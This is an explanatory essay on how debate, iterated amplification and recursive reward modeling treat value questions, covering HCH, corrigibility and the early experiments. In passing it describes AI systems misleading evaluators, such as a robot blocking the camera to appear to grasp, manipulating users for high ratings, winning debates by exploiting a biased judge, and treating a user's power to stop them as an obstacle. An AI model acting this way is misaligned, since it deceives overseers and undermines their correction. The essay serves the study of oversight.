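# How the authors of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling treated questions of value

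## Three proposals for supervising what people cannot check

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are three methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. A small group of researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed them between 2016 and 2019, and the field now calls them scalable oversight methods. All three rely on human judgment to set an AI system's aims. This matters most for value-laden questions, which facts alone cannot settle because the answers depend partly on what is good, fair or wanted. An example is whether a city should build the cheaper transit line or the one that serves more isolated districts.

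### Learning from comparisons

The three proposals grew out of an experiment that OpenAI and DeepMind ran together. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did without the formula. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, or both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behavior, adds the numbers up over each clip, and turns the two totals, R1 and R2, into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

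P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If two clips have equal total scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. If one clip leads by a point, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is about 73 percent. The researchers fitted the network to the recorded choices, allowing a 10 percent chance that the person had answered at random. Meanwhile, they trained the AI system to earn high scores from the network and kept sending new clips of its behavior to the contractors.

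Learning from human comparisons took surprisingly little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison and gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip. In the racing game Enduro, they trained a car to keep level with the other cars, although the game awards points for passing them. The comparisons were enough to teach the car what someone wanted, even though nothing about the game makes keeping level the correct way to drive.

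The same experiments revealed the weakness. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that to the evaluators it appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do so only because they could see what had gone wrong.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves, and a system can copy them. Other tasks, such as the backflip, people cannot do but can recognize when done well. The hardest tasks to supervise are those where an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. Human comparisons fail on these tasks because, if people rate a plausible bad answer above a good one, the reward model learns to score plausible bad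 answers higher and the AI system learns to produce them.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called tasks that people cannot check "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One could wait to see how the economy does, but each data point would take years. One could also train a system on something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but they warned that a system heavily optimized for that measure may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

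A system can mislead people without intending to. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell pointed out that a system trained on human data may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people rate best. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing AI safety research over to AI systems, raises a version of the same worry. It argues that training pressure concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

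### Three ways to help the judge

Each proposal keeps the human judgment and tries to give the person better help in making it.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, hands them to copies of the current AI, and combines the replies. The AI then learns to imitate the person working with the copies, and the cycle repeats with the improved AI. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, originated the method and set it out in an October 2018 paper with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, says the method assumes that a person who cannot judge the whole task can still identify its parts and do the smallest ones unaided.

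Irving, Christiano and Amodei, also at OpenAI, had proposed debate in May of that year. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which one said the most true and useful things. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, November 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. People train one AI on human ratings, then use it to help them rate the work of a more capable one. That second system helps them rate a third, and so on.

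Amplification reached print after debate, but Irving and colleagues wrote that they found debate "while trying to better understand amplification". They matched the two schemes part by part. The system that answers questions in amplification corresponds to a debater, and the component that combines the subanswers corresponds to the judge. The schemes differ in who picks the next question. In basic amplification, a person picks it, or a model that imitates one. In debate, an opponent picks it and wins by finding the weak spot, so debate could still work where no human would think of the revealing question. Irving and colleagues also drew an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In that theory, long adversarial games and deep chains of subquestions solve exactly the same class of problems, known as PSPACE. The analogy assumes a judge with limited computing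 power who never makes mistakes, which is a large assumption to make about people.

Christiano described the relationship more bluntly in a comment under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post that introduced the DeepMind paper. He and Irving believed that debate and amplification were nearly equivalent, in that probably both would work or neither would. Leike and colleagues had described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. In the same discussion, Leike recalled that his team had thought amplification "quite different" while they were developing the idea, and Christiano agreed that they had reached it mostly independently. Leike also counted debate as an instance of amplification, but Christiano replied that, on the face of it, debate does not fit the definition.

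The labels matter little, but the similarity between the proposals has a drawback, which Wei Dai raised in a comment in that thread. He was glad that more people would work on Christiano's program, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wasn't going to produce an approach whose success or failure was uncorrelated with it. If people turn out to be bad at weighing values even with help, all three proposals will suffer. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* has since warned of a more technical shared problem, that debate and recursive reward modeling may both break down on hard-to-supervise tasks because neither has a good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

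### Why facts and values came as one problem

None of the three proposals uses the simpler plan of letting the AI learn the facts from the world and asking people only about their values. Irving and Askell gave the fullest explanation of why.

The basic procedure they describe is to ask people many times whether an action or outcome is better or worse, and to train on the answers. For a system that produces statements, they write, the "better" ones might include that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants, and that many people dislike rain. Read literally, all three are statements of fact, the last a fact about what people like. The value judgment is made in the rating, when someone decides that the statement was a good thing to say. A single rating records both that the statement was accurate and that it was worth making, without showing how much each contributed.

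Values also depend on facts for their content. Irving and Askell give the example of a rule that mentions gender, which a model can apply only if it can recognize gender. They cite work by Buolamwini and Gebru on commercial classifiers that erred on 1 percent of white men and on up to 34 percent of black women. A system could have the right rule and still apply it unjustly. In a talk at the EA Global conference in London in 2018, Askell made a similar point about the principle that one should not harm people needlessly. Almost everyone accepts the principle and sees that pushing someone over during a handshake breaks it, while pushing someone out of the path of a car does not. A machine has to learn to recognize harm and to tell when it is justified, and people's agreement on the principle doesn't teach it either. She concluded that the difficulty lies in ordinary cases at least as much as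 in the trolley problems of moral philosophy.

All three proposals mix questions of fact with questions of value. Amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei remark in passing, "usually involves both facts and value judgments". In debate, the judge gives a single verdict on which statements are true and useful. For recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, but they don't separate facts from values, so someone who rates medical advice is still rating its accuracy and its kindness at once.

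Irving and Askell did hope to partly separate facts from values. Because people are slow and expensive, they proposed adding books and the internet to the training data. Ideally, the system would treat these only as information about the world and rely on the human answers to tell good patterns from bad. That would be hard to achieve, because books are full of opinions about what is good, and a system that learns patterns from them will pick up those opinions too.

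### What would count as a right answer

A rating can be wrong about human values only if those values exist apart from the rating. Irving and Askell define human values, roughly, as "whatever it is that causes people to choose one option over another", suitably corrected by reflection and taking differences between groups into account. They mean all of a person's detailed preferences rather than broad goals like happiness or loyalty. Alignment then means making AI systems reliably do what people want. For most of the paper they consider a single person, because they think aligning AI with one person is hard enough. Leike and colleagues make the same simplification and set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

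The phrase "corrected by reflection" carries most of the weight, since Irving and Askell did not expect direct answers to be reliable. They gave four reasons:

- People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favoring their own group, and a quick answer mostly reflects fast intuition where one would want some slow deliberation as well.
- They may lack the knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice can turn on details of both medicine and law.
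- The question may take more thinking than a person can do, as with designing the best transit system.
- What is correct may be local to a community. In a trust game, where one player hands money to another who decides how much to return, the right amount to return may be at least half in one community and something else in another.

The trust game differs from the other examples in this list. More time and knowledge would help with bias, ignorance and overload, but here the difficulty is partly in asking the right question. Irving and Askell note that one could find the local standard by asking earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. So a purely factual question about behavior can fail to reveal even a norm that belongs entirely to one community.

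Irving and Askell held that the idea of a right answer is still meaningful in all these cases. For them, the aligned answer is the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps to avoid them. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls used for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit together. Irving and Askell's version puts more weight on removing ignorance and haste.

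"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" expects people and cultures to still disagree about good and bad even at reflective equilibrium. It counts a system as aligned if the system recognizes what it does not know and chooses actions that are acceptable however the dispute is resolved. If the system cannot find such an action, it can return the question to people or do nothing. The paper admits that doing nothing does not help a driver whose brakes have failed, but considers it usually a safe fallback over the long term. That seems optimistic for questions where delay is itself one of the disputed options.

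Irving and Askell also distinguished actions that humans consider good from actions that are good "in some objective and universal sense", whatever most people now think of them. They had a practical reason for aiming only at what humans consider good. Philosophers dispute whether objective goodness exists, and whichever side is right, nobody can yet collect labels for it to train on. Irving and Askell's target includes conclusions that people might reach through reflection, even if hardly anyone holds them today, but not moral truths that no amount of human reflection would reach.

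Irving and Askell were unsure whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for real people. The concept suggests that each person has an inner rational self obscured by errors, and they cite the economist Robert Sugden against this idea. In the research they draw on, moral judgment comes from a messy combination of brain areas, with reasoning playing a limited but significant part. If so, the same person might reach different answers through two equally careful courses of reflection, and no single answer would be the one they would give after reflection. Irving and Askell replied that a method like debate does not require philosophical consistency, since a conversation meant to convince someone makes sense even when that person relies on intuition and emotion. They added that it was not obvious the method would work under those conditions, and took this as a reason to run experiments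 with people.

Another, simpler obstacle is that nobody has unlimited time to think. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said this calls for a definition that divides the thinking among many people or over parts of an argument, and that can also serve as a training algorithm. He named amplification as the first such definition and debate as a variant of it. On this view, the procedure approximates the ideal and is used in its place. Christiano's idealized form of amplification, HCH, in which a person consults simulated copies of themselves, is the most literal attempt to specify such a procedure.

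## Amplification: what a person would conclude with unlimited help

### A goal set by a simulated person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), six years before the amplification paper, Christiano tried to describe a process of reflection precisely enough to serve as a machine's goal. He built on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that one can indirectly describe what is good by describing how to find out what is good.

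Christiano's definition starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, based on brain scans, and places the modeled person in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer. The person can think for as long as they like, simulate colleagues, and study the AI itself. They then output a number, and the AI's only goal is to make that number as high as possible. Since the person can base the number on how the AI behaves, the AI should do best by behaving as the person would want after this reflection. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only needs to reason about how it would come out, much as we can be sure that a decent person would not reward torture even if we don't know the rest of their ethics.

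Christiano thought this was the first precise goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, meaning that a system could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause something terrible, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post announcing the essay on the forum LessWrong, he wrote more bluntly, "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". The appeal was that people facing a possible catastrophe could leave the philosophy "to someone on a more relaxed schedule", without even deciding what kind of thing moral truth is. In a later discussion of a rival design, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one commenter still liked Christiano's for being "more agnostic about meta-ethics".

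The goal was precise enough for readers to identify specific ways it might fail. Small early choices might send the reflection in different directions. A person with an unlimited computer might get absorbed in entertainment and never finish. If selfishness turned out to be the right morality, the simulated people could direct the AI to serve them instead of the living. Christiano himself worried that anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would realize they were in a thought experiment, and might then change their mind about how much people in thought experiments matter. By December 2014 he considered this kind of drift a particularly severe problem for the 2012 design, and he was more comfortable asking what he would say after a few hours at his desk.

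### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano published a simpler construction, in a post that LessWrong later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man named Hugh has a question-answering machine, which answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. As an equation:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCH

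HCH is defined in terms of itself, which makes it a fixed point. If Hugh has HCH as a helper, his own answers are the same as the helper's.

Suppose Hugh has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and living near his aging parents. He splits the question three ways and gives each part to a copy. Each copy splits its part three ways again, down to the fourth level below Hugh, where the copies answer directly. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 consultations, counting Hugh's own. The first two splits might look like this:

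| Hugh asks | The copy who gets the question asks | Facts or values |
|---|---|---|
| What would the job do for me? | How much more would I keep after tax and rent? Where would it lead in five years? What is the extra money worth to me? | Two questions of fact, one of value |
| What will my parents need? | How is their health likely to change? Who else could help? How fast could I get there in an emergency? | Facts |
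| How much does being near them matter? | What do they want from me? What would I miss? What do I owe them? | One fact about their wishes, two questions of value |

The factual lines of questioning end in things that Hugh can look up. "How fast could I get there?" leads to "Would the new employer let me leave at short notice?" and then to "How many days of family leave does the contract give?" A line about values may end in a memory instead. "What would I miss?" might lead to "Would I mind losing ordinary Sundays more than birthdays?" and then to "How did I feel the last time I spent three months away?" The copy that asked the last question then has to decide how much the memory proves.

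In 81 of the 121 consultations a copy answers directly, and in the other 40 someone combines three answers into one. Most of the weighing happens at those 40 points, including some in the factual branches, where a copy has to decide whether a three-hour journey is fast enough. Hugh might then learn that the job would leave him 9,000 dollars a year better off, that his parents will probably need weekly help within three years, and that he would miss the Sundays more than he had thought. He now knows much more about his situation and something more about himself, but he has no rule for weighing the Sundays against the money, so he has to judge that himself. The procedure also doesn't require him to ask what his parents want if he never thought to.

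Christiano and colleagues sketched a longer example of the same kind, comparing two designs for a public transit system. Many of their subquestions are technical, such as current usage or the cost of comparable projects. But under the total cost of each design, they list interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and evaluating "our intrinsic time preferences", which means deciding how much to care about later costs compared with present ones. They hoped that the AI would pick up such value judgments while it learned to make good decisions, and that it could eventually help with the weighing itself. The AI would then be predicting how the person would weigh things, and the person would have to notice if the prediction was off.

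### "Enlightened judgment" and its conditions

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", an idea close to the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell later used. He also wrote that it had plenty of problems. Since nobody can build the infinite tree, he defined variants that someone might be able to build:

- **HCHᴾ** uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
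- **max-HCHᴬ** uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A. Its answer is whatever A produces when it tries to get the best evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** uses a prediction market, in which people bet on what the person will say after consulting that same market.

In HCHᴾ, the algorithm P only has to predict a person who has P's own help. Christiano stressed that this is totally different from P's best guess about the ideal HCH. He expected HCHᴾ to give worse predictions but to be easier to implement. The iterated amplification described in his 2018 paper trains a system of roughly this kind.

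In the best case, Christiano wrote, these systems would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside them, and would agree with the person's enlightened judgment. They clearly could not be more capable than that component, and he did not know whether they would be as capable. He guessed that the reinforcement learning version probably could be and the other two probably could not. He was also unsure whether the results would still reflect the person's judgment. He added the condition that the person be "suitably prudent and wise", which is demanding because every copy in the tree shares any imprudence in the original. Being more guarded may make the answers more likely to serve the person's interests but the system as a whole less capable. He left open whether anyone could be careful enough and still get the full benefit.

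In the discussion under the 2018 version, a commenter called cousin_it pointed out that the equation for HCH probably has many solutions, some of them weird. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. The equation also has many solutions if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because each copy then repeats what the next one told it, and any answer fits. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions never ends. If a bad solution exists, he wrote, somebody has to rule it out. Two other commenters, Vaniver and Richard_Kennaway, suggested that Hugh should only ask questions smaller than the one he received. The job example meets that condition. The 81 copies at the bottom consult nobody, so their answers determine those of the 27 above them, and so on up to Hugh. A limit like this guarantees a single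 answer, though it could still be a bad one that every copy on the way up finds persuasive.

The other main objection is that many short consultations may not add up to one long reflection. In the same thread, cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. Together they would work for more than a billion days, or about three million years, but nobody would think for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that they could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass along pointers to material too long to read. He added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus.

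People who expect HCH to match long reflection often think of a task like choosing where to live. A person with unlimited time could inspect every neighborhood in hundreds of cities, and many copies could do the same if each rated one feature of one neighborhood and passed the rating upward. This works because safety in one district has little to do with walkability in another. It is less clear that moral reflection divides up so well. Hugh might understand what he owes his parents only after living with a decision for years, which a copy with one day cannot do. But it is also unclear what thousands of years of human thought would lead to, and HCH is at least a definite procedure to argue about.

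### Acting before ethics is settled

HCH describes an ideal answer, but an AI has to act long before anyone could compute one. Christiano had been working on this problem since December 2014, when he proposed approval-directed agents. His example agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur needs no theory of what makes the world good, but he does need ratings that reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. If Hugh would rate a safe detour at, say, 0.995, Arthur takes the detour. Rating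 the detour this way requires Hugh to make a value judgment about delay and death, but only for this one choice.

In Paul Christiano's "Approval-directed agents", an agent called Arthur takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. This limits what Arthur can do, because he acts only on plans that look good to both of them. Christiano proposed improving the overseer and the agent together in small steps, which amplification was later designed to do.

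In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano drew a related distinction between two ways for an AI to learn what someone wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences about the very long term, well enough that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A narrow learner picks up the smaller aims the person is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious learner has to handle population ethics and other questions on which people contradict themselves, and Christiano doubted that there is always a single fact about what he wants in such cases. He admitted that ambitious learning might be necessary in the end, but thought narrow learning would go further than it first appears, because people's ordinary aims include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they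 want. On Arbital he grouped narrow learners with approval-directed agents and systems that imitate people, calling them all "act-based". He argued that they are robust to certain errors because even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to rule out killing them.

Christiano called an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed and in control, and clarify their own preferences. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that such a system doesn't have to share humanity's values or philosophical views exactly. Even if it knows the user's preferences only roughly, it can tell that the user would want it to understand them better, so it will help correct its own errors and build successors that do the same. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. This mattered for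 amplification because values might drift a little with every round of training. He expected the system to keep correcting that drift as long as it never destroyed corrigibility.

This also explains why Christiano defined "AI alignment" narrowly in April 2018. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Such an AI is still aligned if it mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Finding out which thing is right is a separate problem. The definition still leaves much to the system's judgment, including when a question is important enough to interrupt the user. Christiano still used this definition, under the name "intent alignment", when Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He took a similar view of decision theory, the study of rational choice, writing in *Indirect decision theory* that he was not convinced it was impossible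 to delegate it to an AI.

In a forum exchange about amplification, Christiano explained that the copies should ask what to do given that their estimate of the user's values is only a best guess, rather than which behavior is best according to that estimate. Acting on the estimate is unsafe otherwise, because a system that treats it as final has no reason to check it with the user and might treat the user's ability to stop it as an obstacle. Even "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" is risky to ask alone, so he suggested also asking for the method's pros and cons.

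In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. He wrote that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, it would make no sense to call any of its behavior corrigible. Christiano replied that if corrigibility is a useful concept, nobody has defined it precisely yet, and that he knew of no training method that would ensure it. A year earlier he had argued that it is fairly easy to predict whether a plan would mislead someone. That helps against lies, but an AI can change what a person values without saying anything false, and objecting to that requires a view about which influences are legitimate.

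Christiano had written that the problems his definition leaves out were "much less urgent", but after Wei Dai objected, he agreed that a definition was the wrong place to set priorities. Dai's wider objection was that the users themselves are unreliable. Christiano also accepted that amplification might lead to a world where moral progress falls behind other kinds because nobody has managed to automate it. He was aiming for an AI that could discuss that risk coherently with people and act sensibly given its own limits.

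### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five problems from computer science. One was to find where a given item ends up when the same shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find its place after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item starting there would be after 10 more. The other tasks were to evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of a tree.

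No person took part in the experiments. A hard-coded algorithm played the human role and split each question into smaller ones, and a second model learned to imitate it so that the researchers could use the algorithm less often. The AI started out answering at random, and nobody ever gave it the correct answer to a hard question. It first learned to answer questions that need no help, such as where two shuffles put an item, and those answers then made somewhat harder questions solvable.

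The method worked on all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than a system trained on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, but the algorithm acting as the expert had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

None of the tasks involved values. The researchers wrote that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Questions of value are even further from what the experiments tested. Anyone who correctly combines the two halves of the shuffle problem gets the same result, which a computer can check. But two sensible people could receive the same three reports about Hugh's job and his parents and reach opposite conclusions, with no answer key to show which of them combined the reports correctly.

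In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano remained relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. He said he might change his mind depending on whether AI systems become deceptive, how they respond to simple oversight, and how much progress the field makes over the coming years. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post on his blog, Jan Leike reports that his team spent much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear right answers, and did not get far. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, they are a poor test of amplification, which can improve on a person's first answer only where more thinking helps.

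## Debate: moral questions before a biased judge

Irving and colleagues described the simplest version of debate in five steps:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, such as "Should we interview Eve?" along with Eve's résumé.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
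5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each of them only for winning.

The debaters choose their own answers, so both can defend the same one. Once the debaters are trained, users can skip the argument and take the opening answer, because a debater that plays well opens with the answer it can best defend. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting.

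"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate should stop only when neither side can change the judge's mind. The debaters correct each other only on facts. Neither questions the judge's preference for warm places, though it also affects the decision. In a similar example from Askell's 2018 talk, one debater points out that a road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. The buyer cares so much about hills that saving $100 on the other bike can't make up for it, so the opponent should concede. The debaters have identified the buyer's strongest preference, but they haven't asked whether it is a good one.

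### What the theorem covers

Irving and colleagues supported the method with a result from complexity theory. Let H be the judge's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q, and Bob makes one reply y, then Alice can win whenever

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x for which the judge says yes whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more statements and replies to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the length of the question, perfect debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

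Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and Bob says which half. They keep splitting the disputed half until, after about 20 rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to add up a few counts and check whether that number is prime.

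The proof starts with a problem that already has right answers and a judge chosen for being able to check them. Nobody can choose a judge that way for a moral question. H is then whatever the actual judge would decide, and perfect play finds the answer that this judge would accept after hearing the best objections. With a judge who has opposite values, the mathematics works equally well and may give the opposite answer. Irving and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula. The theorem shows how far debate can extend a judge's standards, but not whether those standards are morally right.

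### How ethics enters the debate

In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Lucas Perry, remarked that the word "useful" in the judge's instructions brings in a lot of ethics. Irving replied that if someone asks the debaters "What should we do?", the useful answer is the right action. He said a good debate therefore has to get into why actions are good, including ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and strategy. The debaters would argue about values as they argue about everything else, and he proposed no separate procedure for them.

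Irving also said he expected no "magic in decision making", meaning that a very smart person with a better way to decide something should be able to explain it somehow. This is a strong assumption about ethics, where people often feel surer of a conclusion than of any reason they can give for it.

His main example came from a field experiment on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés white-sounding names and the other half African-American-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African-American-sounding names got one for about every 15, a difference as large as the effect of eight more years of experience.

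Suppose a company asks the debaters whether to interview Lakisha. Her résumé is identical to Emily's, and the judge has already decided to interview Emily. Alice answers no and argues that Lakisha doesn't seem like a good fit for the team. Bob answers yes and points out that the two résumés are identical.

A judge who doesn't want to discriminate compares the résumés, sees that Bob is right and declares him the winner. Over many such debates, the debaters learn that they lose when they make vague remarks about fit, and their opening answers stop depending on the candidate's name.

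A judge who is comfortable with the bias may decide differently. Alice replies to Bob that the firm's clients are used to dealing with a certain kind of person, and the judge finds that sensible. Bob can call it discrimination, but this judge doesn't mind. Alice wins, and training rewards her for the remark. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell similarly warned that a system might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing.

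If the clients do prefer white staff, Alice's statement is true and Bob has no lie to refute. So even if lying is always harder than refuting a lie, a biased judge can reach a bad verdict by giving a true statement too much weight.

Real discrimination is also harder to point out. Bertrand and Mullainathan typically sent each employer four different résumés, and the effect of the names appeared only across many applications. In a single hiring decision, Bob would often have to argue from statistics, and Irving and colleagues admitted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

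Irving still thought debate had an advantage over amplification. In the interview he described people who don't want to be racist but have never considered that they might be. When they break the hiring question into parts, their answers can end up racist because nobody asks whether the applicant's name is affecting the decision. In a debate, one side could raise that question to win. This helps a judge who would object to the bias after noticing it, but not one who would accept it.

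### When the judge is the weak point

Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which two people argue about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog before a judge who can't see it. Each debater can reveal one pixel. In informal play the honest side usually won, because lies about a picture soon conflict with other parts of it. If a liar says that a cat's green eye is a blade of grass, there should be more green above or below it. They acknowledged that someone could believe in debate for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for "complex moral questions", and they asked whether people could be talked out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. The doubt is serious because a wrong moral sentiment may not conflict with anything else the judge believes.

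A related worry was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies:

- use the majority vote of several judges
- find people who are less prone to the bias and give their verdicts more weight
- change the instructions or the conditions, for example by asking what is known instead of what the judge believes
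- train the judges
- find out which questions people can't judge reliably

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" cites evidence that open-mindedness and cognitive ability partly predict how prone someone is to belief bias and, more surprisingly, that strong negative emotions can reduce it. The evidence on time pressure was mixed. Voting helps only if the judges are right more often than not. If 11 independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 25 percent of the time. These figures also don't apply to judges who share a prejudice, because their errors aren't independent.

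Some questions would be hard even for an unbiased judge. Irving and colleagues noted that people routinely reason with complex concepts they can't formalize, and that questions that depend on these concepts are challenging to debate. Debate also follows a single line of argument, while many decisions depend on weighing several considerations. One debater can summarize them all and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that it works otherwise, and it is hard to see how fairness and loyalty could be added together. Many moral questions also fit what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

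Irving and Askell thought that debate might help a strong judge, by removing biases and supplying reasoning the judge couldn't have produced alone, but make a weak judge's faults worse. There might then be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They called this only an intuition. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people were on, and it might differ so much between questions that even good judges would fall short on many of them.

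In her talk, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness" and said the idea was speculative. Goodness matters because the judge who accepted Alice's remark about the clients might be an excellent reasoner, and training in logic wouldn't make that judge object to discrimination.

### Winning by admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues didn't expect debate to answer every question. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits not knowing the answer and shows that the debate couldn't settle it. Alice might say, for example, that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To beat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. Debaters have to justify a claim of ignorance because debate would be useless if "we can't know" always won.

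If debaters plead ignorance too often, users will see that they are getting no answers. It is harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent couldn't convince the judge of that, because the result looks like any other confident answer. This second failure seems especially likely on moral questions, since a judge who is sure of a mistaken view has little reason to reward doubt about it. Irving nevertheless relied on the rule about admitting ignorance in the interview, where he hoped that people could put off the hardest moral questions.

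### The early tests

The 2018 paper reported one experiment with machines. The judge was a neural network that had to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, after seeing only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

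The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it was instead allowed to change that answer during the game, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the dark spot that would have ruled out an 8.

The judge could rely on the pixels because neither side could fake them. A debate about fairness has no such evidence where the debate can end, except perhaps a smaller judgment that the judge finds obvious.

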